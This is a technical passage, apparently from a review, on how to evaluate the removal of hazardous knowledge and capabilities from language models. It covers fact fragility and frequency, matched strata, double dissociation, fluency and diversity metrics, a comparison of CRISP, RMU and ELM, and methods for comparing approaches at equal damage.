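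Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models in seven ways, none of them aimed at a particular capability. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and three were standard methods of compressing a model. On 16 short-answer tasks, the order in which abilities failed hardly depended on the kind of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 between two kinds in the same model. They described the decline with one equation:

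share of above-chance accuracy kept = exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. Suppose the target has a fragility of 2 and the retained ability has a fragility of 0.5. Damage of strength 0.35 then leaves 50 percent of the target and 84 percent of the retained ability, even though the damage is not selective.

The format of the answer also affects fragility. n was 1.5 times as large when the model had to write the answer as when it chose among options, and 8 times as large when it had to write the answer twice, separated by a comma. A forget set with written answers and a multiple-choice retain set would therefore show a gap in fragility from format alone. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which abilities are most fragile, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared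 tasks within one format. Their shared order holds only for short answers. On longer tasks such as coding, 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in that order.

### Unlearning common and rare facts

Deliberate unlearning also depends on how often a fact appeared in training. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) first tested this with invented people so that they could control the counts. They generated 10,000 short biographies, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and 60,000 questions about them. One sixth of the people formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. Another sixth formed a low-count group, and half of the people served as the retain set. The researchers used the remaining sixth to measure what the model could still do after unlearning.

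The experiment used four GPT-2 models, trained from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million parameters. The training data included every biography but only the retain group's questions, so the models had to use the biographies to answer questions about anyone else. By the end of training, they scored about 80 percent on these held-out questions for both the high-count and low-count groups. The two groups therefore differed in exposure but had nearly the same accuracy before unlearning.

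Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time for one group, training only on questions. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, its score on the target questions fell below 20 percent for both groups. When they gave the model the beginning of a biography to complete, it still scored about 20 points higher for the high-count group, so testing only with questions would have missed the effect of frequency. SimNPO gave a similar pattern. Refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know", never lowered biography completion below 98 percent for either group, so it changed the response to questions without removing the facts.

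The high-count group was harder to unlearn at every model size. The gap between the two scoring methods was also wider in larger models, because they stopped answering the target questions while completing more of the biographies correctly. A question-based score may therefore overstate forgetting by more in larger models, although even the largest model here was tiny by current standards.

The researchers then turned to OLMo-7B, a model with a public training corpus called Dolma. They counted how often the subject and answer of each fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other, and sorted the facts into three groups by count. They unlearned either the common or the rare group and used the middle group as retain data. The median counts were:

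| Facts | Rare group | Common group |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Books and authors | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 |

One score came from written answers to paraphrased questions, and the other from the probability the model gave to "True" when judging a question and its answer. At a similar loss of general ability, the written-answer score fell less for common facts than for rare ones. Where it fell as far for common facts as for rare ones, the True/False score for common facts stayed above 99 percent. The True/False test seems to include only correct answers, so a model inclined to say "True" would score too well on it, but that inclination doesn't explain why rare facts scored lower.

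The scoring method also affected how much collateral damage appeared. Written answers to unrelated questions got worse, but scores on shortened versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which compare the probabilities of given options, did not. A study that measured forgetting with written answers and retention with these two tests would make the removal look more selective than it was.

### When common facts fall further

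Common facts can be more fragile than rare ones. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models and found that the models usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular entities than on questions about obscure ones. When they removed 5 percent of the layers from a Llama model, it lost 19.1 percent of its previously correct answers about obscure entities and 38 to 40 percent of those about better-known ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset.

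Wang and Bagci object that this study grouped facts by the popularity of the entity in the question. In their data on capitals, the answer's frequency predicted which facts survived even when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival when they held the answer's frequency constant. They also object that the study included facts the intact model didn't know, but that cannot explain the 19.1 percent, which covers only previously correct answers. The model may have guessed some of the surviving answers, such as "politician" for an obscure person's occupation.

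The direction can also depend on the unlearning method. According to *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), closely connected facts were hard to remove with one method but were the most thoroughly forgotten under a version of gradient ascent. In the protein study, filtering hurt predictions most for the viral family that the unfiltered model predicted best. Researchers therefore need to compare target facts with retained facts of the same kind rather than subtract a standard allowance for rarity.

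### Building matched strata

1. Estimate each fact's frequency by counting how often its subject and answer occur close together in the training corpus, and take the logarithm. If the corpus is not public, state the proxy. Wang and Bagci used counts from Dolma for models with undisclosed training data. Wikipedia page views are another option, but they measure only the popularity of the subject.
2. Measure accuracy before the intervention with several phrasings of each question. Use different phrasings to measure the drop, because facts that the model first got right by luck will tend to fall on a second test even if nobody edits the model.
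3. Separate the facts by answer format, and match the number of options and the length of the answer in tokens.
4. Divide both sets into strata, which are groups of facts similar in all these respects.
5. Compare the drops within each stratum and average the differences:

matched gap = Σ wₛ × (target dropₛ − retain dropₛ)

The weight wₛ is the share of target facts in stratum s. The researcher has to leave out target facts that have no retained counterpart, and should report how many there are.

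Facts that a model recalls equally accurately can still differ in how easily damage removes them, as the invented biographies show. A more direct way to measure this fragility is to damage the intact model at random and record which facts survive. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, survival under random damage was a better predictor of which facts compression would remove than answer frequency was, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 compared with 0.23 to 0.37.

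Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the same idea to score how hard a text is to unlearn. They add small random noise δ to the weights θ and compute

MRD = | average over δ of Σ (Pₜ(θ) − Pₜ(θ + δ)) / Pₜ(θ) |

where Pₜ is the log-probability of token t. A low score means that noise barely changes the model's predictions, which they take as a sign that the text will be hard to unlearn. The sum tends to grow with length, so researchers still need to match on length. Feng and colleagues also found that NPO preserved the model better than GradDiff for most choices of forget samples but worse for some, so an unmatched choice of facts can even reverse a ranking of methods.

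The control term in S corrects for a fragile target only if the control intervention does real damage. Zeroing a few random neurons often does too little. A more informative control is random damage strong enough to lower the retain score as much as the targeted intervention does.

### A 15-point effect that disappears

Suppose a researcher tests 200 target facts and 200 retained facts, all of which the intact model answers correctly in writing. After the intervention, the model has lost 25 percent of the target facts and 10 percent of the retained ones. These invented results look like a selective effect of 15 points until the researcher divides the facts by frequency:

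| Stratum | Target facts lost | Retained facts lost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0 |
| Common | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 0 |
| All | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 15 |

The intervention damaged target and retained facts equally when they were equally common. The target score fell further only because 80 percent of the target facts were rare, compared with 20 percent of the retained facts.

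The mix could also be reversed, so that most target facts are common and most retained facts are rare. If the intervention then removes an extra 15 percent of the target facts in each stratum, the model loses 18 of 40 rare target facts and 32 of 160 common ones, or 25 percent in total. It also loses 25 percent of the retained facts, because 160 of them are rare. The unmatched comparison therefore shows no selectivity, even though the matched gap is 15 points.

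Matching reduces precision. In the first example, the result depends largely on 40 rare retained facts, and the 95 percent interval for the matched gap runs from about −13 to +13 points. The apparent effect disappears after matching, but a real effect of several points is still possible. Adding rare facts to the retain set would narrow the interval much more than adding common ones.

### Double dissociation

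Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, faced the same problem long before language models existed. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces their solution to a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the brain's temporal lobes can impair discrimination by sight and leave discrimination by touch intact. Teuber pointed out that sight might simply be "more vulnerable to temporal lesions". Tim Shallice later gave the example of a patient who can read frequent words but not infrequent ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for infrequent words, since they may just be harder to read.

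Teuber's solution was to look for a second lesion, in a different place, with the opposite effect, a pattern called a double dissociation. Davies gives an example from memory research, where the definition no longer requires the lesions to be in different places. After brain surgery, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories. Another patient, K.F., could form new long-term memories but remembered only the first of two digits. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain both results, because each patient managed the task that the other failed.

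Shallice showed that double dissociation needs a careful definition. If patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse, B may still be worse than A on both. A single kind of damage, milder in A and more severe in B, could produce both results if performance on task 2 declines steadily with damage while performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses. The stronger pattern is for A to beat B on task 1 and B to beat A on task 2. If both scores depended on a single resource, and neither fell as the resource grew, A could beat B on task 1 only by having more of the resource, so B could not beat A on task 2.

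A crossover rules out that explanation, but it doesn't prove that two tasks use separate systems. Davies notes that both tasks might use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) compares a person allergic to prawns with one allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other can't, yet both foods pass through the same digestive system. Roll and colleagues mention that in 1993 Plaut and Shallice produced opposite deficits in small neural networks that had no separate modules.

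These limits matter less for capability removal, since a developer can remove virology selectively even if it shares most of its mechanisms with other subjects. But Chater's example suggests that an edit could appear to remove virology knowledge while leaving most of it in place, by disabling a small component that the model needs to answer virology questions.

### Removing two subjects in turn

The comparison of virology and plant-biology features already had this design, and it works for any removal method. A researcher removes virology from one copy of a model and cybersecurity from another, then tests both copies on both subjects. Two things must hold:

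- The virology score is lower after removing virology than after removing cybersecurity.
- The cybersecurity score is lower after removing cybersecurity than after removing virology.

Each comparison uses the same questions on two edited models, so a difference in difficulty, frequency or format between the subjects cannot produce the crossover by itself. The two removals don't need to be equally strong either, which helps if one subject is more common in the training data and takes more effort to unlearn. These invented scores, in percent correct, show one result for removing virology and three possible results for removing cybersecurity:

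| Model | Virology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65 | 65 |
| Virology removed | 40 | 60 |
| Cybersecurity removed, result A | 60 | 40 |
| Cybersecurity removed, result B | 30 | 50 |
| Cybersecurity removed, result C | 38 | 30 |

Only result A is a crossover. In result B, virology scores fall further whichever subject the researcher tries to remove, so virology knowledge is probably just more fragile. Result C is easier to misread, because each edited model does worse on its own target than on the other subject. But the model with cybersecurity removed scores lower on both tests, so the researcher cannot rule out that it suffered more general damage.

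Even with result A, the researcher needs a broader retain set. Both differences must also be too large to be due to chance. If the virology scores differ by 20 points and the cybersecurity scores by only 1, the evidence is little stronger than that from a single dissociation.

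## Measuring fluency and diversity of the text

A model can keep its multiple-choice scores but lose the ability to write. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities of four answers at a single position in the text, so the model never has to produce a sentence. When it writes, each word depends on the words before it, and one bad choice can start a repeating loop that continues to the end of the text.

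In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove simulated private information from Llama-2-7b-chat. Three volunteers graded the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, and the average fell from 5.00 to 1.02. Many answers repeated a word such as "at". Yet the MMLU score fell only from 45.2 to 44.2 percent, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, fell from 19.0 to 18.6. The model could still write about arithmetic, so the damage depended on the prompt.

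Researchers need text from three kinds of prompt. Target prompts request the removed capability, adjacent prompts are harmless requests close to it, and unrelated prompts test for general degradation. An average over all three can hide which kind of prompt produced worse text. After one version of NPO, GPT-4o (a language model from OpenAI) rated the fluency of answers at 1.12 on forget questions and 3.76 on retained ones, compared with 4.90 and 4.99 for the intact model.

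All models in a comparison should generate text under the same settings, including the length limit and decoding method. Some repetition loops start late, so a limit of 50 tokens can miss damage that a limit of 500 would reveal. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to produce more loops than random sampling.

### What each measure rewards

The simplest check is the edited model's perplexity on fixed human text. This measures how well the model predicts that text, but it doesn't show what the model writes by itself. When Ji and colleagues zeroed the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B, this perplexity rose only modestly, although the model had stopped giving usable answers.

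A researcher can assess a model's own writing by computing its perplexity under another model. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, call this reverse perplexity. They had edited models write up to 500 tokens in response to WMDP questions and scored the text with Llama3.1-8B. Text scores better when it is more predictable to the second model.

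Entropy measures how varied the word sequences in a text are. If f(k) is the share of the text's n-word sequences that are the sequence k, then

Hₙ = −Σ f(k) × log₂ f(k)

The usual score is a weighted average of the entropies of two- and three-word sequences, E = (H₂ + 2H₃)/3, which is higher when a text repeats itself less. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives the weights as 2/3 and 4/3, which doubles the score without changing any ranking.

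Distinct-n rewards the same thing more simply:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

Longer texts can reach a higher entropy but tend to have a lower distinct-n, so both measures require outputs of equal length. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) instead counts repetitions of sequences of one to four words. An output that kept repeating "Europe." scored 117.

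These measures look within one output. To find out whether a model gives the same stock reply every time, a researcher can draw m samples for one prompt and average their similarity over all pairs:

sample similarity = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), for i < j

Here sim can be the share of words that two outputs have in common, or the cosine between vectors that represent their meaning. Low similarity means the outputs are diverse, which is good for stories but not for questions with one right answer. The samples must be random, because greedy decoding would return the same text each time.

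Another option is a classifier trained to recognize gibberish. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a framework for comparing unlearning methods, apply one to responses on the forget set. The score for M outputs is

(1/M) × Σ P(output is not gibberish)

It rewards text that resembles the clean examples the classifier learned from, whether or not the text answers the question.

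Finally, a language model can grade each output according to written instructions, and the researcher averages the grades. The instructions determine which qualities earn a high grade. Xu and colleagues had the model grade fluency and relevance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, had it grade readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses naturalness and distance in meaning from the forgotten answer.

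### Three outputs, four scores

Suppose three models answer the question "How do vaccines work?" in 12 words each:

| Output | Perplexity under another model | Entropy E (bits) | Distinct-2 | Fluency grade (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the virus is the virus is the virus is the virus is | 2.2 | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0 |
| lantern seven quickly beneath tax purple of river swim doctrine although spoon | 10,000 | 3.37 | 1.00 | 0 |
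| Vaccines train the immune system so that the immune system recognizes viruses | 10 | 3.11 | 0.82 | 2 |

Entropy and distinct-2 can be calculated from the words alone. For example, the loop contains 11 two-word sequences but only three different ones, so its distinct-2 is 3/11. The perplexities use invented probabilities and treat each word as one token. The second model gives each of the first three words in the loop a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine 0.95, because the repetition soon makes them predictable. It gives each random word a probability of 0.0001, and the probabilities it gives the words of the normal answer have a geometric mean of 0.1. The grades use an assumed scale on which incomprehensible or repetitive text gets 0.

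The loop has the lowest perplexity, and the random words have the highest entropy and distinct-2, so a researcher who used only one of these measures would rank a broken output first. The measures are more informative together, because low perplexity with low entropy suggests a loop, while high values of both suggest random words.

The remaining measures add less information here. Perplexity on fixed human text can't distinguish the outputs because it isn't calculated from them. Repeated samples from the looping model would probably be nearly identical, those from the random model would have almost nothing in common, and those from the normal model would fall in between. A gibberish classifier should flag the random words but might miss a loop made from a correct phrase. A fluent but off-topic paragraph, such as one about football, could pass every measure except a grade for relevance.

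Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. After gradient ascent, the perplexity of answers to forget questions improved from 8.60 to 1.33, while the fluency grade GPT-4o gave them fell from 4.90 to 1.01.

Combining measures into one number can create new errors. Xu and colleagues propose a Linguistic Score, the harmonic mean of a perplexity term and two terms for vocabulary richness. The perplexity term is 1/(1 + perplexity), so repetitive loops still score well on it, and a very high perplexity brings the whole score close to zero. In their test with TOFU's invented authors, gradient ascent scored 0.02 and a version of NPO scored 0.000000002, although GPT-4o rated NPO's answers far more fluent (3.76 against 1.03).

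A few bad outputs may explain NPO's low score, because its average perplexity was above a billion. One answer in 200 with a perplexity of a trillion would be enough to raise the average that high. Reporting the median, or averaging the losses before converting them to perplexity, would limit the effect of such outliers. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) still uses the Linguistic Score, but also reports perplexity and graded fluency and relevance.

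### How entropy came to be called fluency

The name "fluency" comes from model editing, which changes single facts in a model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME and a benchmark called CounterFact. To detect edits that made a model repeat itself, they measured the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which drops when text is repetitive, and listed it under "fluency". For example, after one method had changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote "medicine medicine medicine".

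The fluency score fell from 626.6 for intact GPT-2 XL to 383.0 after the worst edits, so it can detect severe damage. It barely differed between ROME (621.9) and a form of fine-tuning (621.4), but when 15 volunteers compared text from the two, they were less likely to prefer ROME's for fluency. Meng and colleagues concluded that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their other measures do not capture.

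Later papers also call this formula "fluency". *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* uses it for model editing, and *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses it for unlearning, reporting that its method raised "Fluency" from 0.40 to 0.55. According to that paper, a higher score means more informative and diverse text, but the random words in the example would score higher than the normal answer. "Repetition score" would be a better name. Fluency scores from different papers may also measure entirely different things. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) uses the term for the score on MT-Bench, a test of how useful a model is as an assistant.

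### Why the best score may be a bad sign

Gandikota and colleagues provide good evidence that text measures need the unedited model as a baseline. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares the model's predictions for hazardous text after two introductions, one presenting the writer as an expert and the other as a novice. It then trains the model toward

P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

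where η sets the strength. Words that an expert would be more likely to use than a novice become less probable. A second loss term preserves predictions on other text, and an optional third term trains smaller models to write fluently after target prompts.

On Zephyr-7B, reverse perplexity rose as expected, from 6.0 for the intact model to 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. On Llama3-8B, it fell from 9.1 to 4.5 after ELM and 4.1 after RMU. RMU had the best score there even though it had cut MMLU from 62.1 to 40.1 percent. Since damage can move perplexity in either direction, a large change from the intact model should count as a warning even when it looks like an improvement.

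Repetitive nonsense can also get a good reverse perplexity score. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the training signals for both erasing and fluency with random ones, the edited Zephyr answered a question about viruses with "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and so on. This version had a reverse perplexity of 9.54, better than the 11.0 of full ELM in the same test.

They also trained Zephyr without the erasing term, which provides a useful control. This left its biology score almost unchanged, at 64.8 percent compared with 64.4, but lowered reverse perplexity from 6.0 to 2.7. The other training terms had evidently made the text more predictable, perhaps by teaching stock phrases. Full ELM's perplexity was less than double the intact model's but four times the control's, so using the intact model as the baseline misses much of the effect of erasing.

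An ablation study can likewise collect text from its matched controls on the same prompts.

### CRISP

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, wanted to remove hazardous knowledge while keeping the model able to write about the surrounding subject. CRISP uses SAE features to guide fine-tuning. It first finds the features that are active on many more tokens of the target text than of the retained text. Of these, it keeps the ones whose total activation is at least three times as high on the target text. It then fine-tunes the model with three loss terms:

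- The unlearning term lowers the selected features' activations on target text.
- The retention term penalizes changes in the model's activations on retained text.
- The coherence term does the same for 20 harmless sentences about each subject.

The change is stored in the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model can't simply switch it off, as they could if the developer suppressed the features while the model was running.

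To measure text quality, Ashuach and colleagues gave each model 100 sentence openings per subject, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking". The model continued each one for up to 50 tokens with greedy decoding. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, then graded the continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it covered a given concept, regardless of grammar. The retained-subject scores come from MMLU questions on biology or computer science:

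| Model and target | Method | Target (%) | Retained subject (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | None | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
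| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | None | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| | ELM | 30.8 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 | 1.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | None | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| | ELM | 28.9 | 29.0 | 38.7 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
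| | RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| | CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 0.81 | 1.28 |

The biology removal on Llama was selective, as measured by multiple-choice scores. CRISP removed 86 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on the target and 5 percent on retained biology, while RMU removed 78 and 17 percent. The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. The retained scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of 100 questions, and differences of a few points on a test that small could easily be due to chance.

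CRISP had the highest fluency of the three methods in all four comparisons, but it still damaged the writing. On Llama's biology prompts, fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77, a loss of 38 percent. In the other three comparisons, the loss was 10 to 23 percent. These prompts were mostly about harmless subjects, so the loss is collateral damage. Even the intact models scored well below 2, so a reader who saw only the edited models' scores might blame the edit for the whole shortfall.

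The fall on Llama is too large to be due to chance, but CRISP's lead over RMU is less certain. The published standard deviations are smaller than grades of 0, 1 and 2 can produce. For example, an average of 0.14 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.35, but the paper reports 0.19. Even with the largest standard deviation these grades allow, the fall from 1.24 to 0.77 would be 3.4 standard errors. The lead of 0.21 over RMU could be as little as 1.6 standard errors.

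Sample outputs show different kinds of failure. After RMU, Llama continued "Viral replication requires host cells" with a jumble of words like "is" and "in". After ELM, it wrote "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that." Gemma, after RMU, repeated one correct sentence about carcinogens. The concept grade may not reflect such damage. RMU and CRISP both scored 1.58 for concept on Llama's biology prompts, even though their fluency differed.

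Ashuach and colleagues calculate an overall score as the harmonic mean of 100 minus target accuracy, retained accuracy, MMLU, and each of the two grades multiplied by 50. For biology on Llama, CRISP scored 60.1 and RMU 52.5. With RMU's fluency grade, CRISP would have scored 53.8, so most of its lead depends on how Claude graded 100 short texts. For cybersecurity on Gemma, the intact model scored 52.6 and CRISP 49.0, so by this measure leaving the model alone was better.

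The comparison may also favor CRISP. The researchers tried 200 settings per method but chose among them using only multiple-choice scores, so a different setting might have made RMU or ELM more fluent. ELM did better in its inventors' test, where it lowered the biology score of the similar Llama3-8B to 33.3 percent. Claude wrote the coherence sentences and the test prompts, and both cover topics such as infection and immunity, so CRISP may have protected the kind of text used in the test. When the target was Harry Potter, RMU kept more of Llama's fluency than CRISP did (0.82 against 0.64, down from 0.90).

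### Testing the measures

Researchers have tested measures of forgetting more thoroughly than measures of writing quality. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the forget facts and 30 without them, then checked how well each of 12 metrics told the two groups apart. They report the probability that a model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE, which counts words shared with the reference answer, reached 0.79, and the best metric reached 0.95. They also checked whether each metric's results still held after they stored the weights at lower precision or retrained the model on the forget set.

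All 12 metrics measure memorized content or traces of the training data. The gibberish classifier contributes to the framework's ranking of unlearning methods but was not among the metrics tested. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the test to 20 metrics, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text. Both still judge a metric by how well it detects knowledge, which is the wrong criterion for a fluency metric.

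A researcher could easily adapt the design by collecting normal answers, loops, shuffled sentences and fluent answers to the wrong question, then checking how often a measure ranks the normal answers above the others. Perplexity would probably fail on loops, and entropy on shuffled sentences.

In *ContextBench* (2025), five people rated 80 short texts, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how predictable the text was to a language model. Yet the nonsense in Xu and colleagues' experiment was also very predictable, with a perplexity of 1.33. The results probably differ because few of the 80 texts were repetitive loops, so the less predictable ones really were worse. *ContextBench* aims for a loss between 3 and 9, which excludes extremely predictable text.

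In Xu and colleagues' work, language-model grades agreed well with human ones. Volunteers gave average fluency grades of 1.02 for gradient ascent, 1.18 for NPO and 4.90 for ReLearn, the method Xu and colleagues propose. GPT-4o gave 1.01, 1.11 and 4.94. This agreement supports using language-model grades to find severe damage, but it doesn't establish that they can distinguish 0.77 from 0.56 on a three-step scale. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that two earlier unlearning studies used language models as judges without examining their reliability.

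### Nonsense, refusals and wrong answers

When a model writes nonsense only in response to target prompts, the failure is within the target capability, so it isn't collateral damage as defined here. Researchers disagree about whether it counts as successful unlearning. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* argues that it shouldn't, but common forgetting scores count it as a success because nonsense doesn't contain the forgotten answer. For example, Xu and colleagues' Knowledge Forgetting Rate was 1.00 for gradient ascent and 0.88 for ReLearn, which gives relevant but vague answers.

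Nonsensical output is also weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. When Xu and colleagues switched the edited models to a less precise number format, the forgetting rate fell by 9.7 percent for gradient ascent and 18.2 percent for NPO, and some of the private details reappeared. Zhang and colleagues add that strange responses can reveal to an attacker what the developer tried to remove.

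A fluent refusal is easier for users to understand, but the model can still retain the facts, as it did after the refusal training that Krishnan and colleagues tested. Some text measures penalize refusals for being short. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" repeats no words, yet its entropy is 2.41 bits, compared with 3.11 for the normal answer about vaccines.

A fluent wrong answer may be closest to what a model retrained without the data would write, since such a model would often guess. But it can mislead people. When asked how a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus contributes to cancer, a model edited with ELM suggested that the virus had mutated into a form of "computer virus". A fluency score would not reveal the error because the text was readable. A less absurd error could harm someone looking for medical information.

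For a public assistant, a refusal seems the best response to a hazardous request, as long as a separate test checks whether the model still has the knowledge. Nonsensical output may be harmless if it occurs only on such requests. But nonsense after a prompt such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking" is damage, because the user hasn't asked for anything the developer meant to remove.

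## Comparing methods at equal damage

Almost every removal method has a strength setting, such as a learning rate, a number of features to ablate or a threshold for filtering documents. A stronger setting usually removes more of the target capability and does more collateral damage. A study that tests each method at only one setting can't separate the quality of the methods from the effect of the settings its researchers chose.

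In the CRISP experiments on removing biology knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more of the target knowledge and CRISP kept more general knowledge. A weaker RMU setting might have matched CRISP on both scores, but one result per method isn't enough to tell. An equal-damage comparison compares removal at the same retained performance, or damage at the same level of removal.

### Sweeping the strength

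The most direct approach is to run each method at several strengths and record what the model lost on the target and on retained material. These invented results give both losses as shares of above-chance accuracy:

| Setting | Target lost (%) | Retained ability lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, weak | 30 | 2 |
| Method A, medium | 55 | 6 |
| Method A, strong | 90 | 20 |
| Method B, weak | 50 | 2 |
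| Method B, medium | 75 | 8 |
| Method B, strong | 80 | 25 |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. B's weak setting dominates A's weak setting, but A's strong setting dominates B's strong setting. The four settings that no tested setting dominates form the Pareto frontier.

A researcher can plot retained loss on the horizontal axis and target loss on the vertical axis, join each method's points, and read off the removal at a fixed level of damage. At a retained loss of 6 percent, A removes 55 percent of the target and B removes about 67 percent. At a retained loss of 20 percent, A removes 90 percent and B about 79 percent. Neither method is better overall, so the choice depends on how much damage the developer can accept. A developer who needs to remove 75 percent of the target would lose 8 percent of the retained ability with B and about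 14 percent with A.

Some of these figures are interpolated between tested settings, so the researcher should check them with actual runs before relying on them. The medium setting of A is on the frontier only because nobody ran B slightly below its medium setting. Each method should also be tested at the same number of settings, because a method with 200 has more chances of a lucky result than a method with five.

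### Blending weights until retention is equal

Sweeping a fine-tuning method means repeating the unlearning for every setting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed a cheaper way to adjust strength after unlearning has finished. They blend the edited weights with the original ones:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × edited weights

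At α = 0 the blended model is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fully edited one. Each method is tested at the largest α where the blended model still keeps a set share of the original model's score on retained data. The methods are then compared by how much of the forget set remains in each blended model.

Wang and colleagues use extraction strength as their score. It equals 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that the model must be given to complete the rest exactly, so a higher score means stronger memorization. They chose it from five candidates because it ranked models most consistently before and after attempts to recover the forgotten material.

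The problem they wanted to solve shows up clearly with gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent brought extraction strength close to zero on the forget set, but also on the retained data. NPO kept more of both. These are the scores after blending, for Llama-2-7B models that had to forget 10 percent of TOFU's invented authors:

| Method | Retained data | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.828 | 0.831 |
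| GradDiff | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on retained data | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| Preference optimization | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| RMU | 0.787 | 0.753 |

GradDiff, penalized gradient ascent and NPO have the same retained score to three decimals, so their scores on the forget set can be compared directly. GradDiff is the oldest and simplest of the three, and it removed the most. Plain gradient ascent did worse than NPO on both measures.

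The match is not always this good. When the same model had to forget 5 percent of the authors, gradient ascent kept 94 percent of the original retained score and NPO kept 87 percent. NPO forgot much better (0.110 against 0.703) but did more damage. With 1 percent to forget, gradient ascent beat NPO on both measures, so the ranking of the methods depends on the task.

Wang and colleagues prefer blending to tuning each method because small changes in a method's own settings often caused large jumps in performance, while blending changed it smoothly. But a blend is not the model that a gentler run of the method would produce. Gradient ascent, for example, might do better if it stopped early than if it destroyed the model and the original weights were then mixed back in. The result for a blend is therefore an estimate of what the method can do, except for a developer who would deploy the blend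 itself.

Blending also requires two sets of weights that started from the same model, so it doesn't work for data filtering. Averaging the weights of separately trained models usually produces a broken model.

### Matching the amount of forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, made the opposite comparison, bringing several methods to the same level of forgetting and measuring what the models kept. Their own method also builds a stopping point into training. It minimizes the loss on retained data, subject to the condition that the loss on the forget set is at least c. A multiplier λ controls how hard the training pushes toward forgetting, and each step updates it to

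new λ = max(0, λ + μ × (c − forget loss))

where μ sets how quickly it reacts. While the forget loss is below c, λ grows. Once the forget loss exceeds c, λ shrinks, and when it reaches zero the model trains only on the retained data.

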